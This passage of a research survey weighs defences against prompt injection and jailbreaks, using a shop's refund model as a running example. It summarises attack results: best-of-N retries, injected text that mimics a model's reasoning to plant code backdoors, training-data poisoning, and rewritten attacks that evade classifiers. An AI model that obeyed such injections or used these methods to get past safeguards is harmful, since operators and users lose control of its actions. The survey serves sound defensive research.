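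Better evidence could make the assumption more credible. Researchers could alter each suffix hundreds of times and report the lowest α they find, which would show whether a few suffixes account for most of the surviving attacks. They could also let attackers optimise for survival with ten or a hundred times the usual budget. If the number of changes that the most robust suffix withstands stopped growing, that would suggest fragility is a property of the model more than a by-product of how GCG searches. These tests should include reasoning models, since the fitted curves come from two small models that were not trained for long reasoning. The strongest support would be a proof, from a model's weights, that any suffix able to jailbreak it must stop working after a few changes. The shop could then drop the assumption, at least for suffixes, but none of these papers offers one.

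## The view that more reasoning makes models robust in practice

Some researchers measure whether models resist manipulation better when they reason for longer, without trying to prove a guarantee. The refund model may follow any instruction in the email if it reasons for only a few tokens, but with a few thousand it can compare the email with the shop's rules and work out which instructions come from the shop. The defender doesn't have to garble the prompt or predict the kind of attack, and longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too.

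### Giving o1 more time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust. They varied how much reasoning they requested and measured how often attacks succeeded, without training the models to resist those attacks.

The simplest tasks were maths problems. The prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked block of text, in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model, which had up to 25 attempts and received feedback on its failures. In a separate task, the model answered questions from a web page that contained planted instructions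 to output the word "COMPROMISED".

For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though not always steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, because a model with very little reasoning often failed to do the extra multiplication.

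Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They succeeded at every level, but needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level (22.6) as at the lowest (11.0). Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning helped little with ambiguous misuse requests. When an attacking model could rephrase a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Often it removed any sign of bad intent, and the target gave general information that the grader still counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the target's rules. They note that a model must tell instructions from data, have rules to follow, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar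 cases. They say their results concern only the last requirement. More reasoning may therefore help the shop enforce a clear rule such as "no refunds after 30 days", but it can't settle what a vague rule such as "refund reasonable requests" means.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Some prompts made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the longest 5% of runs than on runs of median length, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

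### One long chain or many parallel chains

Longer reasoning can change how likely each chain is to reach the desired answer on the attacked prompt, while a majority vote only makes the more likely answer win more often. If longer reasoning raised the chance of "no" on an edited email from 0.4 to 0.6 per chain, an 11-vote majority would return "no" 75% of the time instead of 25%. So the shop can usefully combine the two, but the o1 experiments don't guarantee that reasoning will make the right answer more likely than the wrong one on an untested email.

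In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that voting gave limited protection against prompt injection. In one of their examples, four of five sampled responses followed the attacker's instructions, so the majority answer did too. They attribute such failures to the injected text pushing every sample towards the same error.

Their own defence, SecInfer, gives each sample different standing instructions and then selects the response that best fits the original task. For a classification task, it discards answers outside the permitted labels before voting, so one valid answer can beat four invalid ones. For free text, it groups similar responses and asks a judge model to choose. SecInfer held up well against six attacks designed for it, but it has no certificate. Filtering by label wouldn't help the shop, because the "yes" that a dishonest customer wants is a permitted answer.

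With the same number of tokens, a few reasoning chains that build on earlier attempts tend to be more accurate than many separate ones. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found this in 95.6% of the configurations they tried, across five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. They did not measure resistance to attack, and an attack that misleads the model in its first attempt could also affect the attempts that build on it.

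### When the reasoning itself can do harm

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on 12 open models. They controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a token limit and asking for a final answer, and by adding "Wait," to keep a model going when it tried to stop early.

Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. The share of attempts in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every limit. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on planted instructions mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions in the data. They also used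 fairly simple attacks, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for the attacker's content in the reasoning instead of the final answer. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They explain the decline with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, then a chain of L tokens contains a harmful one with probability at least

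1 − (1 − p*)^L.

With p* at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret has leaked once it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read. But a model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning and then reject it, which doesn't harm the shop. Hiding the reasoning helps, though contestants in one competition still extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

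Hidden reasoning can also cause damage if the model can use tools before it finishes reasoning. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided every unsafe tool call with a limit of 100 tokens, but only about 87% with a limit of 8,000.

### Which models benefit

Longer reasoning helped o1 much less on images. As McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) recount in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, photographs subtly altered to fool another model also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

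McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when a model's training data resembles the attacked data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. A model has to make sense of an altered image before it can follow any instruction about it, and training on attacked images makes that easier.

To test this, they attacked three related vision models that had received no training, light training or heavy training on attacked images. They added computation crudely, by repeating a correct description of the image up to five times in the prompt. With large distortions, this raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no training on attacked images. With smaller distortions, which are closer to what the lightly trained model had seen, the number for that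 model also rose, from 19 to 27. These results fit the hypothesis, but repeating a correct description to a model is very different from letting it reason.

They also tried actual chains of thought on 200 attacked photographs. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the untrained model, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant in their test. The gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 photographs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the benefits differ between the models. Their result for InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained for long reasoning, is more relevant. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens made that model significantly more robust only after the researchers had trained its image-reading component on attacked images.

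If the hypothesis also holds for text, longer reasoning should help the shop more against tricks that resemble the model's training examples than against new ones.

### Results from 2026

Newer reasoning models are often harder to talk out of a correct answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged nine of them over eight rounds with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. Eight were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy (95%) but averaged 86% under challenge, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The newer models differ from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

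*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it switched reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen-Flash, acting as an agent. Plainly worded injected instructions succeeded more often with reasoning on in all four settings tested, and in banking tasks their success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goal but no better at recognising the attack. The same effect could explain why attacks on o1 sometimes became more successful at first.

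Brief reasoning doesn't seem to help models detect attacks either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested as a detector had a lower F1 score when it reasoned first. The F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. The reasoning budgets were small, about 1,000 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models, so longer reasoning might still help.

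Some attacks work through the reasoning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested models trained on data that an attacker had poisoned to make them insert advertisements. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time, however long the models reasoned. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models with injected text that resembled the model's own reasoning. This text achieved goals such as planting a backdoor in a code repository up to 50% of the time. Text that resembled an ordinary user's message never achieved the same goals, so an evaluator who tried only that version would have measured perfect robustness.

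### Why failed attacks say little about random defences

Failed attacks are especially weak evidence when a defence is random. Chen and colleagues ran their strengthened attack on 50 harmful prompts, with full access to three models and their defences. With four deterministic defences tested on each model, robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. Against three defences that randomly alter the prompt, including SmoothLLM, the models still refused 62% to 88% of the time.

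Chen and colleagues treat the robustness figures for random defences as a loose upper bound, because randomness can hide successful attacks from the search without removing them. Their attack could add 20 tokens, enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a safety detector, so they expect a detector's true robustness to be low. Yet the attack still failed more than 60% of the time against a detector with a random defence.

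The search compares small changes to the customer's email and keeps the better one, but randomness in the model's answers makes the better one hard to identify. Suppose one version gets a "yes" 30% of the time and another 35% of the time. If the customer runs each once, the better version comes out ahead only about a quarter of the time, and more than half the comparisons are ties. To pick the better version 95% of the time, the customer needs roughly 470 runs of each. An attack that uses one run per candidate therefore moves almost at random, while one that uses hundreds can make steady progress.

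The problem may also affect the evidence on longer reasoning. In their attack with full access to the model, Zaremba and colleagues optimised against chains they had sampled earlier, but the model produced new chains when they tested the attack. Longer chains can vary in more ways, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from a less effective search for attacks.

### Attackers can sample too

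Randomness also gives an attacker a reason to try again. If an attack succeeds with probability p per try, the probability that at least one of q independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^q.

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | above 99.9% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries below 1%, the shop needs p to be no more than about one in 100,000. To show this by sampling, at 99% confidence, the shop would need about 460,000 runs without a successful attack, and the result would cover only the one email tested.

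Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that attackers can succeed much more often by retrying. For each of 159 harmful requests, they sent randomly altered versions until one worked or they had tried 10,000. They succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time.

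A successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. A majority of 11 chains would give a harmful answer to such a prompt only 1.2% of the time, but an attacker who submitted it 100 times would still have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could also look for a version of the prompt that succeeds more than half the time, and voting would make that version succeed even more often.

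### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues found that the growth in average success roughly followed a power law, which let them predict the result of 10,000 tries from 1,000. In the formula above, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both can be true. The chance of failure does shrink exponentially for any one request, but requests differ in p, and after many tries the remaining failures come mostly from a few requests with a very small p. If the distribution of p has the right shape near zero, the exponential curves average out to a power law.

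In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that the power law is only approximate. Its exponent measures how quickly the share of unbroken requests shrinks as tries increase. Ten times as many tries break about a fifth of the remaining requests if the exponent is 0.1, and 99% if it is 2. In Biroli's experiments on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. A defender who fits a fixed power law to a small test will therefore overestimate how many requests survive a large attack.

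Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once an attacker has enough tries to break nearly all of them, the hardest request determines the rest of the curve, and the curve for that one request declines exponentially. The absolute success rates are less certain than the shape of the curve. When people checked responses from one model that the main automated judge had marked unsafe, they considered only 14% harmful. The main findings held under a stricter judge.

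The same differences between cases appear in tests of commercial models. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. If instead 60% of cases had a 7.8% chance per attempt and the rest were immune, the rates would be 33% and 60%, much closer to the measurements.

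Results also depend heavily on the environment a model works in. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded, as did 78.6% of attacks allowed up to 200 attempts. Adding safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

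By July 2026, the results were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures compare complete products, so they don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, they would show with 99% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3.5%.

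Few developers publish enough data for such calculations. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts.

A defence that stops more single attempts can still be weaker against repeated ones. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that asks the model to judge a request and answer it in the same response. On Gemma-2-9B it stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, yet the attacker obtained 12 of 100 harmful behaviours within 100 attempts each. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but the attacker obtained only 10 behaviours because the classifier's failures were concentrated on a few requests.

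When a model judges whether a prompt is safe and answers it in the same random response, each retry also gives the attacker a new safety verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with no randomness, which always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. An attacker can still change the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, varying the wording raised the number of behaviours that got past a separate classifier from 13 to 57.

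## The view that guarantees come from checking outputs and limiting actions

Nobody can predict how a model will respond to every possible attack, so some researchers look for guarantees that don't depend on its response. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the model completely. Under that assumption, a proof has to be about something outside the model, such as a program that checks its answers or limits its actions.

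### Sampling until a checker accepts

Checking works best in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. When a user states a theorem in Lean and asks a model to prove it, the system can sample a chain, pass the proposed proof to the kernel, and try again if the kernel rejects it. An attacker who rewrites the whole prompt may stop the model from finding a proof, but can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. The user only has to prevent the attacker from changing the theorem statement that the kernel checks the proof against.

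Sampling affects how long it takes to find a proof. If each independent chain produces a valid proof with probability p, finding one takes 1/p tries on average. Each retry raises the user's chance of at least one success, just as it does for an attacker. Even a model that is almost always wrong can therefore be useful with a checker. At p = 0.1, a majority of 11 chains would be right only about three times in 10,000, while finding a valid proof with a checker takes ten tries on average.

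This depends on the checker being sound. Suppose the user instead has a learned verifier (a model trained to judge answers) that accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that a chain is correct | Average tries with a sound checker | Tries for a 99% chance of success | Accepted answers that are wrong with the learned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 | 8% |
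| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 91% |

An attack that lowers p from 0.1 to 0.001 makes a Lean user wait 100 times as long, but with the learned verifier, the same attack makes most accepted answers wrong.

An attacker may also raise the 1% by searching for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of attack on PIGuard, a classifier trained to remove injected instructions from data before an agent reads it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set. Another language model then rewrote the attacks over six rounds, seeing only how often each version worked, and 28% succeeded. One successful attack was a fake bill that gave the attacker's account number and contained no sentence that read like a command. PIGuard judges inputs, but a learned verifier of answers would probably be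 vulnerable in a similar way.

Even a Lean proof can compile with gaps, because Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for missing steps. A model may use it if the system keeps sampling until something compiles. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and it relies on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and any openly declared assumptions.

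### When the formal statement is not what the user meant

A checked proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the user intended. In one of Koomullil's experiments, a Lean-checked program allowed an agent's file operations only if they met declared conditions. It blocked 67% of injected unsafe operations, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The other 33% got past the program because the declared conditions didn't cover them, even though the proofs were valid.

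In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used Claude to help produce about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs about agents that read untrusted text. The proof checker Isabelle verified every proof, but Dongol still had to compare each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version by hand.

The central definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker can send it some text and see different results depending on which of the two secrets is the real one. The real agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent leaks every pair that the real agent leaks, possibly in response to a different text.

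This definition allows for intended disclosures. If an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary request wouldn't. But the definition also allows some unintended disclosures. Suppose the shop's agent tells customers whether a guessed voucher code is right. For any two codes, there is a guess that gets different answers, so the reference agent already leaks every pair. If an injected instruction then makes the real agent send the code itself, the agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol points out this problem and offers a stricter definition that avoids it. Checking the proofs in Isabelle could not have revealed the problem, because the proofs about the first definition are all correct.

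### Rules for a model that reads untrusted text

No proof checker can establish that a customer deserves a refund, but a shop can write a program that pays only to the card used for the order, never more than the price, and never after 30 days. These rules give the same result however often a customer retries, so even if each attempt has a small chance of fooling the model, repeated attempts can't produce a payment the rules forbid.

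One simple design uses separate agents for reading and acting. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, collected 649 attacks that had made an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They split the assistant into one agent that read emails but couldn't send them, and another that could send emails but saw only the first agent's summary. Two of the attacks still worked, but none did when the summary had to follow a fixed format. However, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive summarising.

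CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the agent further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in values such as a date or an amount. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. An email can therefore change a value in the plan but can't add a step.

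This is a form of information-flow control, which uses labels to track data through a system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that depends even partly on untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the permitted readers, and anything derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

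Under two rules based on these labels, an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision is based entirely on trusted data, and it may send data only to permitted readers. With suitable settings, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions.

### What the proofs cover

Dongol's main theorem concerns a fence, a program that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. By the theorem, a fence makes any plan relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. When the real agent makes an injected call, the fence denies it with no visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At every other step the two agents do the same thing, so the attacker receives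 the same messages from both.

The theorem covers random decoding by treating the model's random choices as if the attacker had made them. It therefore holds at any temperature and for any number of chains, and the defender doesn't need to estimate a probability. But it assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and that neither the secrets nor the fence's refusals affect when the model follows an injection. Real models may not satisfy the second assumption, since their prompts often contain private data and error messages.

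The fence also has to act in time. If it withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read both an untrusted message and a secret, the agent can send an injected email before the tool is withdrawn. Similarly, if a user approves the next email whatever it says, an injected email can use up that approval, so it is safer to approve the exact text and recipient.

Dongol also analysed a simplified version of CaMeL's normal mode. Its checks prevented leaks whatever the second model answered, but they also blocked the honest reply. When the plan chose between sending 1 and 0 based on the second model's answer, an attacker could still learn something about the user's private notes, although neither number was private. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol leaves analysing it to future work.

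All of these results concern leaks, so they don't cover an email that gets a fraudulent refund approved without revealing a secret. The integrity rule in FIDES does cover this case, but only by blocking every refund whose approval depends on the customer's email.

### What the limits cost

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite a modest drop in task completion for CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Ma and colleagues found much larger drops with five cheaper models on three of AgentDojo's task groups. Their attack figures are for rewritten attacks.

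| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

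CaMeL lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate by 30 percentage points to stop about one attack in a hundred. That is a poor tradeoff unless the shop expects much stronger attacks than these. Newer designs may reduce task completion less. ROPE, which also tracks where values come from, lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by 7 points and let through 4.4% of the rewritten attacks.

Rewriting the attacks barely changed the results for CaMeL. It had more effect on DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model to judge instructions, and raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against privilege rules. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack written to evade Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one small model and one hand-written attack. They also warn that researchers have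 tested most such defences mainly on fixed sets of attacks.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Flowsh*. Once an injection reached the model, the attacker could write the model's output directly, so a better-worded injection could not have given the attacker more control over it. Their defence, FLOWSH, applies information-flow rules to an agent's command line. None of the 40 attacks against it succeeded, while all 51 attacks against an unrestricted agent did.

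Without human help, the agent with FLOWSH completed 58.8% of office tasks, compared with 94.1% for the unrestricted agent. The FLOWSH agent succeeded in all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but in 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. When a person could approve blocked actions, it completed 88.2% of tasks, with 1.2 requests per completed task. An agent that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe completed 96.1%, but needed 6.7 requests per completed task.

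Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons of completed tasks miss the benefit of this reduction in requests, since real agents already ask people to confirm important actions. The reduction matters because people stop reading the requests. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent. By contrast, the simulated approver in the FLOWSH experiment never made a mistake. Kolluri and colleagues reduce requests further by letting users mark a whole document as trusted, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in that email, the approval covers that instruction too.

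### Where no sound checker exists

Those who favour sampling certificates can reply that most language tasks have no sound checker. No program can prove that a summary is fair or that a complaint is justified. Koomullil's method for ordinary text splits an answer into claims, has a model judge whether the retrieved passages support or contradict each one, and uses Lean to verify what follows from those judgements. An attacker can still target the judging model. Koomullil says the framework isn't intended for creative writing or open-ended generation.

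Limits on actions don't make an answer correct either. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model entirely under an attacker's control. Their strictest rules blocked every severe action, but the attacker still achieved something in 23.1% of episodes, such as writing a false report to a permitted file or putting a phishing link in a permitted email. They conclude that checking the details of each action more closely can't prevent this.

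The shop has the same problem with a customer who invents a convincing story about a recent order. The refund goes to the right card, for the right amount, within 30 days, so it breaks none of the shop's payment rules. Under the integrity rule in FIDES, a person would have to approve every refund that depends on a customer's email. To automate these decisions, the shop has to accept a "yes" or "no" from a model that has read the email. FIDES can restrict the model's output to those two words. This stops the email from changing the amount or recipient, but the email can still turn a "no" into a "yes".

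A sampling certificate can protect that one decision. For example, it can use masking if the customer can change only a few words, or a vote over separately processed passages if the evidence comes from several sources. The payment rules limit the damage when the certificate doesn't apply. If the shop's software allows at most 20 automatic refunds a day of up to $50 each, manipulated emails can cost the shop no more than $1,000 a day, even if they fool the model every time.

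## Does random decoding protect against a changed prompt?

The certificates that cover an edited email depend on the shop masking the email or dividing the evidence among its chains. A reasoning model already picks its tokens at random, but that randomness is not enough in general, as one example shows.

Suppose a customer emails "I have now used the kettle", and the model answers "no" with probability 0.99. If the customer changes "now" to "not", the model answers "yes" with probability 0.99. A majority vote over 11 chains gives "no" for the first email and "yes" for the second, with less than a one in a billion chance of a different result in each case, and adding more chains makes that chance even smaller.

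Sampling on the original email can't reveal how the model would answer the edited one. Another model could behave identically on the original email but answer "no" to the edited one. Even a million votes on the original email would have the same distribution for both models, so no statistical test on those votes could tell them apart. A guarantee about the edited email therefore needs additional information about how the model responds to changed prompts.

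A model also should not ignore every small edit, since this one reverses the customer's claim. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that arithmetic has infinitely many problems in which changing one token changes the right answer.

### When sampling would be enough

The missing fact could be a limit on the logits, the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. Suppose someone has proved that no allowed edit moves any logit by more than Δ, whatever the model has written so far. At temperature T, a token with logit u has probability

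p = e^(u/T) / (sum of e^(v/T) over the logits v of all tokens).

The edit changes the top of this fraction by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), and the bottom by at most the same factor, so p changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T). The probability of a chain is the product of its token probabilities. For a chain of L tokens, the factor is therefore at most e^ε, where

ε = 2ΔL/T.

The probability of "no" is the sum of the probabilities of all chains that end in "no", so it also changes by a factor of at most e^ε. At worst, the edit divides the leading answer's probability by e^ε and multiplies the runner-up's by e^ε. The leading answer stays ahead if its original probability is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's.

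With 1,000 tokens, a temperature of 1 and Δ = 0.001, ε is 2 and the required ratio is e⁴, or about 55. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, "no" needs a probability of at least 98.2%. The shop can relax this requirement slightly because the two probabilities add up to one. The edit can multiply the probability of "yes" by at most e², or 7.4, so "yes" stays below one half if it starts below 6.8%. Sixty-six chains without a "yes" would show with 99% confidence that it starts below 6.8%. If the shop could prove this value of Δ, it could certify its answer without masking anything.

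### The connection to differential privacy

This argument comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing results computed from personal records without revealing much about any one record. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. In 2007, McSherry and Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism, which picks each output with a probability proportional to

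e^(ε · score / 2Δ),

where Δ is the most that a changed record can alter a score. If ε = 2Δ/T, the exponent is simply the score divided by T, which is how a language model samples a token. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) makes this connection in order to disguise who wrote a text. For the shop, the email takes the place of the database and an edited token takes the place of a changed record.

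Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied the same definition to images, with pixels as the records. Their system, PixelDP, is the early form of randomized smoothing mentioned at the start. It certifies the top label if

p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average scores of the top two labels over the noisy copies, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. With δ = 0, this is the condition derived above. On ImageNet, PixelDP reached 60% certified accuracy against changes of total size 0.1, but the noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

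PixelDP adds noise to the image itself or after an early layer, where it is easy to calculate how far an attacker can change the values. The guarantee carries through all later layers as long as they don't use the original image. Lecuyer and colleagues advise against adding the noise deeper in the network, because the bounds become looser with every layer.

Decoding randomness is poorly placed to protect against an edited prompt, for two reasons. It enters after the last layer, and the model uses the prompt again for every token it generates. The edit can therefore influence the output again at each token, which is why ε is proportional to L. Prompt noise avoids both problems because it changes the email before the model processes it.

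A defender can force Δ to be small by clipping the logits to a fixed range. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, use this to have a model paraphrase a document without giving away its author. If all logits lie between b₁ and b₂, they prove that a paraphrase of n tokens has

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T,

however much the document changes. That would cover even a customer who rewrites the whole email. But to get ε = 2 for a chain of 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, the shop would have to squeeze all the logits to within 0.001 of each other. The model would then pick almost evenly from its whole vocabulary and write gibberish. With a range of 20, which lets one token dominate a vocabulary of 50,000, ε is 40,000. Utpala and colleagues compare methods by how often an attacker identifies the author, and not by ε.

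### Longer chains and higher temperatures

The factor e^ε describes the unluckiest possible chain, in which the edit pushes every token's probability as far as it can in the same direction. In most chains the pushes partly cancel, and a calculation based on averages gives a better bound. For one token, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities before and after the edit. The average of this quantity, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is at most Δ²/(2T²). Over L tokens the averages add up to at most LΔ²/(2T²). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then shows that the probability of any answer changes by at most

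Δ√L / (2T).

For two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the table gives the probability of "no" that each bound requires for "no" to stay the majority answer.

| Largest logit change Δ | Tokens in the chain | ε | Needed by the worst-chain bound | Needed by the averaged bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.932 | 0.516 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 20 | 0.999999999 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.999999999 | 0.66 |
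| 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 | practically 1 | no guarantee |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | practically 1 | no guarantee |

At ε = 20, the worst-chain bound would require about 4.5 billion sampled chains without a "yes". The averaged bound is far more useful when Δ is tiny, but it also weakens as the chain gets longer. At Δ = 0.1, it stops giving any guarantee after 100 tokens, and many reasoning models write thousands. Prompt edits that matter can move logits by much more than 0.1. If the kettle model answered with a single token, some logit would have to move by at least 4.6 to take "no" from 99% to 1%.

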